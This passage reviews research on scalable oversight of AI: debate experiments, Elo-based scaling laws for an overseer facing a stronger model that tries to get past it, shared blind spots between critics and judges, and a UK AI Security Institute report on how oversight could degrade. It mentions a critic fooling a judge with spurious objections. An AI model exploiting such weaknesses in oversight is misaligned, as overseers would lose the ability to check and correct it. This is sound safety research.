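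Debate training went less well in a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, which Kenton and colleagues cite. Solutions became more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the study's easier problems, which the model could mostly solve before training.

### How the chance of success changes with the gap

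Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat supervision as a game between an overseer and a stronger opponent that tries to get past it. They rate each model with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer's score in the game is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, then

P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equal scores give the overseer a 50% chance. A 200-point deficit gives 24%, and a 400-point deficit gives 1/11, or about 9%.

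A model's score in a particular game isn't the same as its general ability. Engels and colleagues assume that the game score is flat while a model is too weak to play, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and becomes flat again once the model can't play any better. If *g* is general ability, and the rise begins at g₁ and ends at g₂, the score between those points is

E(g) = E₁ + α·(g − g₁),

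where E₁ is the score on the lower plateau and α is the number of points gained in the game per point of general ability. The overseer and the opponent have separate lines. A game suits supervision if the overseer's line starts higher or rises faster.

The debate experiments used 20 questions from each of four question sets, with the judge as the overseer and the debaters as its opponents. On three of the sets, the judge's score rose with its general ability, while the debaters' scores stayed roughly constant as theirs rose, so greater general ability didn't make debaters harder to judge. On the fourth set, general ability made little difference to either score.

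The researchers also studied supervision in stages, where a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and adding stages helps only when the game already favours the overseer. Suppose an opponent is 400 points stronger than the overseer in general ability, each point of general ability adds one point in the game, and the game gives the overseer a 400-point advantage when the two are equally able. A single stage succeeds 50% of the time. Two stages of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together. Without the built-in advantage, one stage succeeds 9% of the time and two stages succeed 6% of the time.

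For a general gap of 400 points, the fitted lines give debate a 51.7% chance of success with the best number of stages, and the other games 9% to 14%. The comparison favors debate, because a judge that picks a side at random is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. The 51.7% is also an extrapolation, since the models in the study spanned only 274 points of general ability, from Llama-3.2-3B at 1103 to GPT-4o at 1377.

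### Whether debate survives shared mistakes

Debate exposes a wrong answer only if one debater sees the flaw. Two copies of a model have the same blind spots, and a judge from the same developer may share some of them. Experiments that assign each debater one of two fixed answers hide this problem, because one debater always argues for the correct answer, even if neither copy would have found it. In practice the generator writes the answer, and a critic that makes the same mistake will find nothing wrong.

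A critic helps a judge less when both tend to miss the same wrong answers. Suppose a judge misses 40 of 100 wrong answers, its critic misses 30, and the judge rejects an answer whenever either of them finds the flaw. If their misses are independent, about 12 wrong answers get through. If they both miss the same 25, then 25 get through, and the critic catches 15 of the judge's misses instead of about 28.

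The nearest evidence comes from Elasky and colleagues, who used the same model as proposer and critic, and only judges from the same developer. When the critic erred, it mostly endorsed wrong answers rather than inventing faults in correct ones. The judges that benefited scored within 3 points of the critic's macro-F1, so they seem to have adopted its misses along with its insights. The study doesn't show how many of the critic's wrong endorsements the judge would also have made on its own.

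Replacing one participant with a model from another family may not be enough to improve the verdicts. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, tested a procedure in which two roles propose findings for and against a claim and an auditor checks each finding. Using a larger auditor, or one from another family, made the verdicts neither more accurate (77% to 81%) nor more independent of a single judge's verdicts. On 300 claims, the best single judge was right on 186. Combining that judge with the procedure raised the number to 195, and asking the judge five times and taking the majority answer raised it to 196 at similar cost.

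Models from different families can also agree on a mistake before any debate starts. In one chemistry question in *LLMs as a Jury*, all four models named the right product but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure, so no pair of them would have had anything to debate.

None of these studies separately analyzes the questions on which the debaters and the judge make the same mistake, so whether debate works on them remains untested. An experiment could have each model answer alone, group the questions by which models got them wrong, and measure how often the judge catches errors in each group, with and without a critic.

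### The UK AI Security Institute's report

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, examined oversight more broadly in its May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight*. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts about how developers audit models, monitor them and investigate incidents. The institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says that existing techniques largely work for today's systems but depend on properties that may not last, such as models reasoning in text that people can read. The report identifies more than twenty ways oversight could degrade and concludes that newer methods aren't yet mature enough to make up for the loss.

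The report covers less than debate is meant to achieve. Taylor writes that the report's notion of oversight is weaker than scalable oversight, which concerns whether supervision can be robust enough to train superhuman systems. The report's ratings of likelihood and severity apply to the period before AI research is fully automated, not to systems far beyond human ability.

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use several kinds of oversight and keep some out of training, as independent checks that are unlikely to fail for the same reasons. Taylor also asks researchers to find out which monitoring methods tend to fail together.
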